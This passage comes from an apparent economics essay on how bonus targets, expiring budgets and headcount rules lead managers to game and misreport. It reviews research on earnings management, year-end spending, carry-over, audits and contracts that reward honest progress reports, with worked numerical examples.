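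Chrysler's sales fell 18% that April, while the industry's fell about 10%. Jensen thinks dealers who saw they would miss the target delayed sales until May. One dealer said that dealers who were falling short became cautious and ordered fewer cars. Chrysler's chief executive blamed difficulties in understanding the program. The monthly figures are consistent with all three accounts. In May, Chrysler gave dealers two more months to make up for a missed target. Jensen expected this to help, because a sale is harder to delay for 90 days than for 30, but not to end the problem.

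Software companies pay salespeople in a similar way. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019) describes a typical plan in which the commission rate is 5% on quarterly sales of $500,000, 8% on $1 million and as much as 25% on $8 million. If each rate applies to the whole quarter's sales, a salesperson who sells $500,000 in each of two quarters earns $50,000, while one who sells $1 million in the first quarter and nothing in the second earns $80,000.

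Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied one large vendor with such a plan. The data covered almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing paid them well, which cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

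One reader of Kwak's summary, who had worked in the industry for 25 years, objected that large discounts need a manager's approval and come mostly from executives trying to meet quarterly targets. Pressure from executives surely adds to discounts at the end of a quarter, but it falls on the whole sales force, whereas Larkin compared what individual salespeople stood to gain.

The 6 to 8% is a cost of the plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan is worthwhile overall, because the plan may also make salespeople work harder. Kwak adds that the plan may attract overconfident people who work for top rates they will probably never reach, and that experienced salespeople would suspect that any replacement was a pay cut.

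### Jensen's straight line

Jensen proposes that companies stop using targets to set pay. The manager's pay would rise by the same amount for every unit of performance, with no threshold, jump, bend or cap. The company could still draw up budgets for planning.

In the constructed example, a straight-line bonus could pay 100 at a result of 100 and 3 more for every extra point. A result of 110 would then pay 130 whether the budget was 90 or 120, so the manager would have no reason to argue for a low budget. Moving a point between years would lower one year's bonus by 3 and raise the other's by 3, so the only reason left to favor one year would be the interest on an earlier payment.

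One benefit is better forecasts. Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage company who understated his demand forecast so that he could easily beat it. The operations staff believed him, and a region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

The line has to stay straight even where pay falls below zero. In the example, a result of 60 would pay −20, so the manager would owe the company money. If the company waives the debt, the manager again loses nothing by making a bad year worse, and the big bath returns. Promotions must not depend on the target either. The company also cannot lower the line after a good year, since that would bring back the ratchet effect. Jensen suggests setting the line several years ahead.

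However, the argument assumes that the manager can only move profit between years, not invent it. A straight line pays 3 for every invented point, at every level of performance. Under the old schedule, a manager at 130 had nothing to gain by claiming 140, but under the straight line the false claim earns 30. Jensen concedes that dishonest managers may still overstate their results, and that only good controls and heavy penalties can stop them. The line gives managers a reason to be honest about forecasts and timing, but not about the total if nobody can check it.

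### Testing targets against piece rates

Whether a linear bonus reduces this kind of lying depends on how guilty people feel about lies of different sizes. Cadsby, Song and Tapon show this in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, using a model in which lying causes guilt. Suppose a target plan pays $3.60 for making nine words from a set of letters, and a piece rate pays $0.40 a word. Someone who has made seven words can gain $3.60 under the target plan by claiming two more, but only $0.80 under the piece rate. If guilt grows quickly with the size of the lie, the target plan will produce more lying.

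But some people may find the first false word hard to claim and the rest easy. Under the piece rate they would keep adding false words, since ten earn $4, while the target plan gives them no reason to claim a total of more than nine words. The model therefore can't predict which plan leads to more lying.

Cadsby and colleagues ran the experiment with 158 students at a Canadian university. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from a set of letters. A third group competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 per round to students at or above the 85th percentile. Another student marked each workbook, but its owner could overrule the marks before reporting a score and collecting the money. The students put their unnamed workbooks in a sealed box. In an extra round, each student had a different set of letters, which later allowed the experimenters to match workbooks to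 reported scores.

| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per person | 41.56 | 43.78 | 42.38 |
| Over-claimed words per person | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
| People who over-claimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

The differences in correct words were too small to distinguish from chance, but students with a target over-claimed more than two and a half times as many words. They were also more likely to lie when they were close to the target of nine. These results support Jensen, with some reservations. About a quarter of the words that students in the target group added against the marker's judgment earned them nothing, and when Cadsby and colleagues counted only false words that paid, the gap was borderline statistically significant. Each plan was also tested in only one session, so something peculiar to a session could have affected the comparison.

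The biggest liar in the experiment was a student paid by piece rate, who claimed 38 false words, almost half of the piece-rate group's total. A company with a linear pay plan may therefore face fewer lies but a few very large ones, which could do more damage to its planning. Cadsby and colleagues deliberately left out audits, but they suggest that checking the largest claims would work well under a piece rate, while a target plan would need random checks among everyone who reports reaching the target.

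Keeping targets but not paying people for reaching them may not be enough to prevent misreporting. Jensen cites an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people close to a goal lied 48% of the time when reaching it earned money. With a goal but no reward, they lied 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.8% when the experimenters only asked them to do their best.

### Effort and risk

An earlier paper by Holmstrom and Milgrom, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), gives conditions under which a straight line is the best possible rule. In their model, the agent sees results build up during the year and can adjust effort at any time. Under a threshold, an agent who starts well can relax, and one who falls far behind may give up. Under a straight line, an extra hour of work earns the same reward on any day of the year.

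The proof assumes that chance affects results in the same way throughout the year, that the agent's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth, and that effort acts like a cost in money. It also assumes that the agent can't falsify the results.

Even then, the line shouldn't be as steep as possible, because a steep line makes the manager's pay depend heavily on luck. In a simple version of the model, the result is effort plus chance. Let effort e cost the manager c·e²/2, let σ² be the variance of the chance part, and let r measure the manager's dislike of risk. If the manager keeps a share b of each extra unit, the best effort is b/c. The company has to compensate the manager for the effort and for the risk, which is equivalent to a cost of r·b²·σ²/2. The share that leaves the most value after both costs is

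b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

If r·c·σ² is 1, the manager should keep half of each extra unit. If the variance due to chance, σ², is four times as large, the share falls to a fifth.

A straight-line bonus can also cost a company more if it can't charge its managers for bad years. Suppose results of 60, 100 and 140 are equally likely. The schedule with a threshold and cap pays 0, 100 and 160, or about 87 on average. A straight line that also pays 3 per point but never goes below zero in these cases pays 0, 120 and 240, or 120 on average. Unless the company can lower salaries by the difference, removing the incentive to shift results between years costs it about 33 more a year.

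Targets may also motivate people. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke of more than 500 studies, about 90% of which found that setting goals improved performance. In one survey, the average gain in real organizations was 16%. Jensen replies that short laboratory tasks give people little time to discover ways of gaming a goal, and that few of the studies measured the harm gaming does.

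He believes this loss usually exceeds the benefit, and that removing it could raise productivity by 50 to 100% where it occurs. His main evidence for gains that large is Donald Roy's 1952 account of a single machine shop, and he acknowledges that good statistical evidence is lacking. The case against thresholds and caps is much better established than the size of the gain from removing them.

### Evidence from company accounts

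In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, a working paper published in final form in 1985, Healy (1984) tested whether executives choose their accounting to suit their bonuses, using 1,527 company-years from 94 large American companies between 1930 and 1980. Healy looked at accruals, the part of reported earnings that does not come from the year's cash flow. Executives have some discretion over them, for instance in how they value inventories.

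Among companies whose bonus plans had no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets when earnings were below the bonus threshold and −1.6% otherwise. This fits the big bath, although negative accruals were about equally common in both groups. To test caps, Healy sorted companies into ten groups, each with similar cash flows. In nine of the ten, companies above their cap had lower accruals than companies without a cap. Companies below their cap had higher accruals than companies without one, also in nine of the ten groups.

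Healy also pointed out a weakness in the test of thresholds. A company with unusually low accruals for ordinary business reasons will have lower earnings, so it is more likely to fall below the threshold. Low accruals would therefore go together with earnings below the threshold even if no executive manipulated anything. Healy also did not find that executives changed accounting methods, such as the formula for depreciation, in the way the bonus theory predicted.

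Later researchers disagreed about the result. Ma and Olson (2026) review the dispute in *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) found no significant difference between companies below the threshold and those in the paying range. Gaver and colleagues (1995) found that companies below the threshold raised their earnings, as executives would if they wanted smooth results. Guidry and colleagues (1999) used data on the business units of one conglomerate and agreed with Healy.

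Ma and Olson's own working paper uses a narrower measure. American companies have to estimate their full-year tax rate during the year. If a company's estimate after three quarters is 30% and it earns $100 million before tax for the year, it should report $70 million after tax. If its bonus threshold is $71 million, lowering the final rate to 29% lets it just reach the threshold. The change in the rate shows how far a company moved its earnings at the last moment, though it can also reflect real new information about the company's taxes.

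In 948 company-years from 2010 to 2017, companies that ended below the threshold raised their tax rates, another example of the big bath, and those further below it raised them more. Companies in the paying range lowered their rates, but the effect was statistically significant only in plans that pay a lump sum at the threshold, which were about 71% of the plans whose terms were known. Bonuses had no detectable effect above the cap. Ma and Olson suggest that executives there care more about the value of their shares, which gives them a reason to keep reported earnings high.

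Ma and Olson found the strongest reductions among companies that would have just missed the threshold at the earlier tax rate. Part of that result follows from how they sorted the companies, because a company that would have missed the threshold but finished above it must have lowered its rate enough to close the gap. The contrast between plans with and without a jump is more convincing, because the same sorting applies to both. It also matches the constructed example, in which removing the jump removed the reason to inflate a weak year but left the reason to take a bath.

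### Evidence from sales

Real decisions leave different evidence, such as changes in sales and prices. In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer (1995) found that, after accounting for calendar effects, manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning than in the middle. In many industries, prices were also substantially lower near the end of the fiscal year, but not enough to explain all of the extra sales. Oyer's explanation is that all salespeople can work harder as a quota deadline approaches, and some can also persuade customers to buy sooner.

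Company-wide sales figures can't easily separate extra effort from shifted orders. Bringing an order forward adds nothing to the company's sales over two years, whereas winning an order through extra effort increases them. Steenburgh concluded in a 2008 study that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder and did little to make them shift orders between periods. This is the main finding against Jensen's view of bonuses for reaching a target. Larkin's result is compatible with Steenburgh's, since the software plan paid sharply rising commission rates and its salespeople could offer large discounts.

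### Stricter accounting rules and clawbacks

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made American executives certify their companies' accounts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation through accruals increased from 1987 until the Act and then declined. Manipulation through real business decisions fell before the Act and rose after it.

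A clawback takes back a bonus that a company has already paid, usually because its accounts were wrong. Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, found a similar shift at companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks. These companies manipulated earnings less through accruals and more through real business decisions, and total manipulation did not fall.

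The manager at 78 in the constructed example shows why this can happen. A false entry that moves 2 points forward gains the manager 34. Suppose a discount would also add 2 points now but subtract 4 next year, so that the manager gains 28. Without a clawback, the manager prefers the false entry. With a clawback, discovery wipes out the gain from the false entry, so the manager prefers the discount once the chance of discovery exceeds about 18%. The accounts are then correct, but the discount leaves the company 2 points worse off over the two years.

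Neither comparison proves that the repair caused the change. The Act applied to American public companies at the same time, just after a stock market collapse and a series of scandals that could have changed executives' behavior anyway. Companies that adopt clawbacks voluntarily may differ from others in ways that also affect their spending. Researchers usually infer real manipulation from unusually low research budgets or unusually high production, and both can have innocent causes. Still, both studies found changes in the direction the theory predicts.

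Executives' own accounts are also consistent with this evidence. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003, with a response rate of about 10%. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if the delay sacrificed some value. In interviews, executives linked their caution about accounting adjustments to the scandals and the new law. Graham and colleagues note that executives may be more willing to admit to changing operations or investment than to adjusting the accounts.

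The survey also raises doubts about how much bonuses matter to top executives. Executives said they met earnings targets mainly to support the share price and protect their careers, and ranked employees' bonuses low among their reasons. But the question did not cover their own bonuses, which people may be reluctant to name as a motive. Ma and Olson's data come from well after the Act, so the Act did not end the use of accounting discretion around bonus thresholds.

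American law has since made clawbacks compulsory for listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already let the authorities recover bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs when misconduct led to a correction of the accounts. In October 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a broader rule, and stock exchanges required companies to have a matching policy by December 2023. The company must recover any bonus that its executive officers would not have earned on the corrected figures, going back three fiscal years, whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule applies only when a company has to correct its accounts, so it does not cover bonuses earned through discounts or research cuts that the company recorded accurately.

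Some companies pay bonuses in advance and take them back if the recipient misses the target, whether or not the accounts were misstated. Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships that randomly assigned $66 million in bonuses to be paid before or after the sales period, with the same targets and amounts. Paying in advance reduced sales by about 5%, which cost $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce attributes such losses partly to stronger incentives for gaming. Because the timing was random, the experiment provides firmer causal evidence than the studies of accounting clawbacks, although it tests a different remedy.

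A manager close to a target can also try to reach it through staffing decisions, which correcting the accounts would not reveal. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms whose bonuses depended on quotas. Managers close to their quota had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's targets. Benson estimates that this reason accounted for 13 to 15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

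## Headcount and budget rules

The sales managers who kept weak salespeople did so to earn a bonus. Managers may also want more staff and money when no bonus depends on it, because a larger team makes their work easier and makes them more important, while the company pays the salaries. In *Why Do Companies Hire Too Many People?* (2024), the industry analyst Josh Bersin writes that finance chiefs assume managers' demand for new people has no limit, so they ration posts among the business units once a year or once a quarter.

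A raise of 100 costs the company 100 and is worth 100 to the manager, but extra staff or budget can be worth much less to the manager than it costs the company. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) models a division manager who gets some private benefit from every dollar the division spends, but less than from a dollar of pay. If that benefit is ten cents on the dollar, an unnecessary hire who costs 100 is worth 10 to the manager, so the company would be much better off paying the manager 11 not to ask for the hire.

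Hiring also differs from a raise, which can end with the year, because a new employee stays on the payroll and changes how later work goes.

A request for staff is a report about the state, because a manager who asks for two engineers is claiming that the work needs them. Only the manager knows whether it does. The company can learn less from the request if managers whose work doesn't need two engineers would also make it.

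### Three rules and the misreports they reward

Many companies send help to teams that say they are behind. A manager who wants a larger team therefore under-reports progress, as the research group did once a success bonus made extra staff worth having.

A company that notices this may instead give new posts to teams that report success. This can be sensible, for example when a product has more customers than its team can serve. But managers who used to claim to be behind now claim to be ahead. Under either rule, every manager who wants a larger team sends whichever report brings one, so the company learns nothing about the work. As with the research group's raises, charging for each post can make the requests informative, but only if the post is worth more to the managers who should get it than to the others.

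Under the third rule, next year's budget depends on this year's spending, so the spending serves as the report and the ratchet effect applies to costs. Suppose a unit has a budget of 100 but needs only 90 this year. If each budget equals the previous year's spending, returning 10 in the first of five years costs the unit 40 over the other four. The unit will therefore spend the 10 on almost anything, and will appear from its records to need 100.

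Headcount can work the same way. *Everyone Has a Plan Until You Step Into the Ring*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), criticizes hiring plans that add a fixed percentage to the previous year's headcount.

### Hiring now to get a larger budget later

Managers can also use permanent staff to attract money when no formula links the two. *Time Consistency and Bureaucratic Budget Competition* (Kessing and Konrad, 2006) analyzes government departments that can't dismiss the people they hire and whose heads care only about their own department's output.

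Suppose two departments, A and B, each have a budget of 100 in year 1. One unit of money pays for one post or one unit of equipment for a year, and a department's output is the square root of the product of its posts and equipment. With 50 of each, output is 50. If A instead pays for 60 posts and 40 units of equipment, its output falls to about 49.

In year 2 the central office has another 200 to divide and wants the highest total output. It can't undo the hiring, and A is short of equipment, so extra money raises output more there. It gives A 109 and B 91. A's output rises to 54.3, B's falls to 45.2, and the total is slightly lower than if A had hired 50 people. If the office had committed to equal budgets, over-hiring would have lowered A's output in both years.

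Kessing and Konrad also surveyed professors at the University of Hamburg, almost all of whom had jobs for life. Of the 238 who replied, 57% believed that filling a vacant professorship brings a department more resources in the medium term. The survey does not show that they hired unnecessary people for this reason. The effect should be weaker in private companies, which can dismiss staff more easily. For companies, the evidence on spending is much better than the evidence on headcount.

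### What expiring budgets do

Most US federal agencies must commit their discretionary money by the end of September or return it to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year.

In a 2013 working-paper version of the article, Liebman and Mahoney describe data on 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7% of the spending, compared with 1.9% if agencies had spread it evenly. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, asking whether he could use any money in the three hours left on the West Coast. In the data,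 spending on contracts below $100,000 in the Pacific time zone rose 75% on the last day of the year, with no such increase for larger contracts.

A late surge in spending isn't necessarily wasteful, since an agency can plan purchases in advance and wait to see whether it can afford them. Liebman and Mahoney measured quality with official ratings of 686 large information technology projects, which together cost $130 billion. The ratings combine cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that about 26% of projects from the last week of the year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% from the rest of the year.

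A few large failures account for part of that gap. When the working paper counts every project equally, whatever its size, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.7% of the others. The difference comes from the information officers' assessments, while the cost and punctuality scores show no clear gap. Liebman and Mahoney trust the assessments more because agencies can reset a project's milestones after missing them. They also compared projects bought by the same office at different times of year and found a similar drop in quality, which is evidence against the explanation that careless offices buy late.

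In their explanation, an agency keeps a reserve because it doesn't know what will come up. If nothing urgent has happened by the time the reserve is about to expire, the agency gives up nothing by spending it. The agency turns to projects it had passed over earlier, and its staff have less time to manage each contract. This can happen even if nobody fears a smaller budget next year.

Companies show the same pattern. Décaire and Sosyura, in *On a Spending Spree*, studied $608.5 billion of advertising by 539 firms from 2010 to 2019. They couldn't see the budgets, so they treated the previous year's spending as the budget, which surveys suggest is close to what many firms do. Managers who had spent less than that by the last month raised their spending by 44% and used, on average, 88% of what remained. Managers who had already reached the previous year's level cut their spending by 46%, even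 when they had good opportunities. The late advertisements reached fewer people for the money and produced fewer sales.

When a firm moved the end of its fiscal year from June to December, for example, the weak results moved with it. There was no surge at firms whose year ended while television networks were selling the best slots for the coming season, because managers with money left over could spend it well. Managers who finished with a surplus tended to get a smaller budget the next year, so they were also penalized for saving.

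Some firms use zero-based budgeting, which requires managers to justify their needs afresh each year, whatever they spent the year before. In slides on the same study, Décaire and Sosyura estimate that the year-end surge was about three-quarters smaller at these firms. The firms chose the method themselves, so other changes in management may explain part of the difference. Zero-based budgeting removes a reason to waste money at the end of the year, but it relies more heavily on what managers say they need, which they can still exaggerate.

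### Carry-over as a repair

An obvious fix is to let units keep the money they don't spend. Since 1992 the US Department of Justice has had special authority to move some unused money into a fund for information technology and similar projects. Liebman and Mahoney compared the share of each kind of spending that fell in the last week of the year.

| | Information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
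| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department has an ordinary surge in spending from funds it can't carry over, but only a small one from funds it can. This is good evidence on timing, because a habit of planning ahead would probably have reduced both surges. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, although that project had the highest rating.

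Letting an agency carry over unspent money works only if the principal leaves those savings alone. Liebman and Mahoney prove that if Congress can't commit to a budget rule, it will cut an agency's next budget by whatever the agency has carried over, so the agency will carry over nothing. If Congress never takes the savings, their simulation suggests that it could cut the budget by 13% and still get the same value. Even with a 50% chance that Congress keeps its promise, carryover would achieve almost three-quarters of the gain. The Justice Department had some reason to worry, since a senator publicly criticized it in 2008 for keeping billions in unspent funds.

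Liebman and Mahoney argue that a unit should keep all of its unspent budget, because a unit that keeps only part will still make some purchases that aren't worth their cost. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) finds that a partial carry-over can be better. In Siemroth's model, spending beyond the year's true need is worth nothing to the principal but something to the manager.

Suppose a unit gets 100 each year and needs 40 this year, and its manager knows it will need 130 next year. A dollar spent on real needs is worth a dollar to the manager, and a dollar spent on comforts is worth 30 cents. With full carry-over, the manager saves 30 of the 60 left over to cover next year's gap and spends the other 30 on comforts. If the company lets the unit keep only half of what it saves, the manager has to save all 60 to have the same 30 next year. Each dollar saved is still worth 50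 cents to the manager, more than the 30 cents from comforts, so the manager spends nothing on comforts and the company gets 30 back.

But if the comforts were worth 60 cents on the dollar to the manager, the manager would spend all 60 on them and leave next year's gap unfilled. The company therefore has to know how much managers value wasteful spending before it can choose the share.

Carry-over also changes which spending the company should audit. Siemroth finds that when budgets expire, audits should cover only spending above some threshold. In the example with full carry-over, a manager who needs 40, 50 or 60 this year spends 70 and saves 30. A manager who spends nearly the full 100 probably needed it, because one who needed less would have saved some. The best audits then cover amounts around 70 and may skip the largest ones.

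Carry-over also makes it more rewarding for a manager to inflate the budget, although it reduces the resulting waste. Neither model captures this, because both assume the budget does not depend on what the unit asks for, but in most companies it does. Suppose a unit needs 100 but persuades the company to give it 120. If unspent money expires, the extra 20 goes on hurried purchases worth perhaps 6 to the manager. If the unit can keep the money for a real project next year, the extra 20 may be worth the full 20.

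Chicago Booth's summary of Liebman and Mahoney's work adds that without a deadline, staff may put off spending they should do now. Siemroth also cites a 2019 model by Khalil and colleagues in which the manager's effort affects costs. In that model, refusing carry-over can lead the manager to work harder and produce more, so the principal is sometimes better off refusing it.

### Spending limits and audits

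Carry-over applies to a budget whose size is already set. Research on capital budgeting examines how much a division should get when only its manager knows what its projects are worth. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, show that a company in this position may invest too little in productive projects and too much in unproductive ones. According to Malenko's summary of their solution, headquarters gives the manager an initial spending limit, and the manager can ask for more at the risk of an audit.

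A constructed example shows why this can be the best rule. The company can't see how much it should invest in a project. If it invests the wrong amount, it loses the square of the error divided by 100. An audit costs 5 and reveals the right amount. The manager gets ten cents of private benefit from each dollar invested, and the limit is 50.

| Project deserves | Loss if the company invests 50 | Best response |
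|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | Pay the manager 3 to invest only 20 |
| 60 | 1 | Keep to the limit |
| 80 | 9 | Audit, then invest 80 |

For the project that deserves 60, an audit would cost more than the mistake it prevents. The loss from a mistake grows with the project's size while the cost of an audit stays the same, so audits become worthwhile for projects that deserve more than about 72. If an audit shows that a claim was false, the manager gets nothing, so no manager with a small project will claim to have a large one. Every audit therefore confirms an honest request, but the audits are still necessary because without them managers would exaggerate.

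A manager with the small project gets a benefit of 5 from investing 50 but only 2 from investing 20. The payment of 3 makes up the difference and saves the company a loss of 9. In Malenko's version of the one-project problem, all reports that are not audited must leave the manager equally well off, or the manager would always send the best-paid one.

### Repeated requests

If the company sets a new limit of 50 each year, the manager can claim a project that deserves 50 every year, and earlier claims don't make later ones any harder. Malenko's solution is a spending account that lasts for the whole relationship. The manager pays for small projects from the account without asking anyone, and the company tops it up over time.

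Suppose the account starts at 150, no project is large enough to audit, and a manager values money next year 10% less than money now. The company lets the unspent balance grow by 10% a year. A manager who takes out 50 in each of the first three years has 17.6 left in year 4, while one who takes out nothing has almost 200. Discounted to year 1, each manager's past and future spending adds up to 150, so neither can gain by pretending that a project is good this year rather than later. The company doesn't have to decide whether a third request in a row is honest, because the request leaves the manager less money for later projects.

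The manager passes large projects to headquarters, which audits them and pays their full cost without touching the account. The audit already keeps the manager honest, so reducing the balance as well would only leave less money for later projects. For the same reason, Malenko finds that headquarters should audit a large enough project even if the account could pay for it.

The balance records earlier requests, and one number is enough here because each project's quality is independent of the last one's. But a research group that is behind this year is likely to be behind next year too, so an unlucky group could empty its account with honest requests and end up with the same balance as a group that had lied. Headcount is also harder to handle because a permanent post uses money every year. To have the same effect, the account would have to be charged the post's expected cost until the launch,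 not just the first year's salary.

The account also depends on commitment. If the company tops up an empty account out of sympathy, the division again loses nothing by making early requests. Malenko's basic model assumes that headquarters never learns how projects turn out. If headquarters does learn the results, the best rule still uses an account, but the top-ups depend on the division's performance.

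*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) treats delegation as a way to save on investigations, so a company should leave more decisions to its managers when investigating projects is expensive. Companies already use parts of such rules. Kyunttsel, an economist who founded an engineering company, writes that most formal approval procedures for capital spending have expiry dates and send a project back to a committee when its cost passes a threshold. The thresholds resemble Malenko's, but the expiry dates give managers a reason to hurry, just as an expiring budget does.

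### If managers are partly honest

Experiments on budget requests show that all these rules are too pessimistic in assuming that managers will tell any lie that earns them more. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001), participants acted as managers who reported a project's cost to a company that could not check it. Many reported honestly even though a higher figure would have earned them more. Later experiments have also found that people often take only part of the gain they could get by lying.

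Whether the company should trust its managers depends on how large a share of the money they take. In a hypothetical example, a project brings the company 65 and is equally likely to cost 40, 50 or 60. Only the manager knows the cost, and the manager keeps any money left over.

Suppose the company pays whatever the manager reports, up to 60. A completely dishonest manager always reports 60, and the company earns 5. If the company instead pays a flat 50, it earns 15 two times out of three, or 10 on average. But it loses the project that costs 60, which would have earned it 5. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) note that in standard models of this problem, the principal sometimes rejects a profitable project to limit what managers can keep.

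A third rule pays the reported cost but accepts no report above 50. Let s be the share of the available gain that managers take, from 0 for complete honesty to 1 for none. The company's average earnings are then:

| Rule | Company earns | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any report up to 60 | 15 − 10s | 15 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Pay a flat 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
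| Pay any report up to 50 | (40 − 10s)/3 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 10 |

Full trust is better than the flat payment if managers take less than half of the gain. But the third rule is better than full trust once they take more than a quarter, and it is never worse than the flat payment. A company that is unsure how honest its managers are should therefore keep the limit and still let them report a lower cost. Under the flat payment, a manager with a cost of 40 gets the full 50, even if he would have reported the 40 honestly.

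This calculation treats honesty as a fixed trait, but honesty also depends on the rule and the setting. In the earlier word-puzzle experiment, people lied more under a target than under a piece rate. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the money left over from an inflated budget. They argue that sharing makes a false report easier to justify. A research group shares its new staff and budget among all its members, so it would probably report less honestly than a manager who would benefit alone.

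Partial honesty is also harder to rely on over several years. In the example, the average is the same whether every manager takes half of the gain or half of the managers take all of it. But if budgets are based on reports and on earlier budgets, the dishonest half ends up with larger teams. Their share of the company's requests grows each year, even if nobody becomes less honest.

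## Contracts that make honest progress reports pay

A company that can't rely on its managers to be honest can use Zhang and Conitzer's program to compute a truthful rule, but the result is a long list of probabilities without an explanation of why the rule works. Economists have worked out the best contract by hand for a few simpler settings, and these solutions show why the agent tells the truth and what that honesty costs the company.

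### A breakthrough that only the group can see

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The company can see the second because it completes the project, but only the group knows when it has made the first. The company pays the running costs until the project ends. The group can secretly divert this money, for instance to a pet project, and makes no progress while it does. The group has no money of its own, so the company can't fine it.

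In this constructed example, the project costs 2.4 a year to run, and the finished product is worth 13.4. Each breakthrough takes another year of work on average, however long the group has already been trying. A year of diverted money is worth 1 to the group.

Suppose first that the company promises a reward for finishing by a fixed date. A group that still lacks the first breakthrough shortly before that date will stop working. With a tenth of a year left, it has about a 0.5% chance of making both breakthroughs, so it would give up the 0.1 it can divert only for a reward of more than 21, which is more than the whole project is worth.

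The company could add an interim deadline and cancel the project unless the group reports the first breakthrough by then. But every group would then report one, and groups without one would divert the money until the final date. Green and Taylor point out that the company could instead pay a group for admitting that it has made no progress. If the payment equals what the group could divert by lying, the group loses nothing by telling the truth, and the company saves the rest of the running costs, though the project ends.

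Green and Taylor's best contract keeps such projects alive for a while. With the numbers above, their formulas give approximately these terms:

- For the first two years, the company asks for no reports.
- At the end of year 2, the soft deadline, it asks whether the group has made the first breakthrough.
- If the group says yes, it gets another year and a half to finish. This is a hard deadline, after which the project ends.
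- If the group says no, it goes on probation. Work continues, but each month the company ends the project with a probability of about 5%, so a group that never reports progress lasts another year and a half on average.
- If the group reports the breakthrough while on probation, it gets a year and a half from that moment.

The reward for finishing shrinks over time. In the first two years, it is 5.5 minus the number of years taken. After a report of progress, it starts at about 4.2 and falls to about 1.7 by the hard deadline.

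At the soft deadline, a group without a breakthrough has three main options:

| What the group does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Claims progress, then diverts the money for a year and a half | 1.5 |
| Admits it has none, then diverts the money while on probation | 1.5 |
| Admits it has none, then works | 1.5 |

In the last case, the group has a 60% chance of making the breakthrough before the company ends the project. After the breakthrough, it can expect 2.5 from working toward the reward, so its expected payoff is 60% of 2.5, or 1.5. It therefore gains nothing by lying and diverting money. It also gains nothing by diverting money earlier, since diverting for two years and then lying yields 2 plus 1.5, the same 3.5 it can expect if it works from the start.

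A group that has made the breakthrough gets 2.5 for reporting it. If it hid its progress to divert money while on probation, it would gain 1 a year but lose the 2.5 if the company ended the project. At the rate at which the company ends projects, the expected loss is about 1.7 a year, so the group reports at once.

The random ending works because the two kinds of group value time differently. A group that needs both breakthroughs has a 9% chance of making them in six months and a 26% chance in a year. It does better with a coin toss between a full year and nothing, which gives it a 13% chance, than with a certain six months. A group that needs only one breakthrough has a 39% chance in six months and a 63% chance in a year. The coin toss gives it only a 32% chance, so it prefers the certain six months. This difference resembles the single-crossing condition, with time in place of staff.

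If the company could watch the work, it would expect to gain 8.6. Getting honest reports under this contract reduces that to about 3.8. The group gets 3.5, and the other 1.3 is lost because about 13% of projects end before the group can finish them, although all of them were worth continuing.

Green and Taylor find some ways to reduce the cost. The company gains from making progress reports slightly troublesome to file, even if a true report takes as much trouble as a false one. The paperwork makes every false claim less attractive, but a group that finishes before the soft deadline never has to do it. The company also gains if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second. It doesn't gain from keeping the group from knowing whether it has made the first breakthrough, because the company would then have to end projects without knowing which had advanced.

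They know of no funder that announces random deadlines, but they note that funders' rules are often vague about what happens when progress is late. The US National Science Foundation, for example, reserved the right to withhold payments from grant holders who missed reporting requirements. Vague rules have an effect similar to random deadlines only if grant holders believe the funder really might stop paying.

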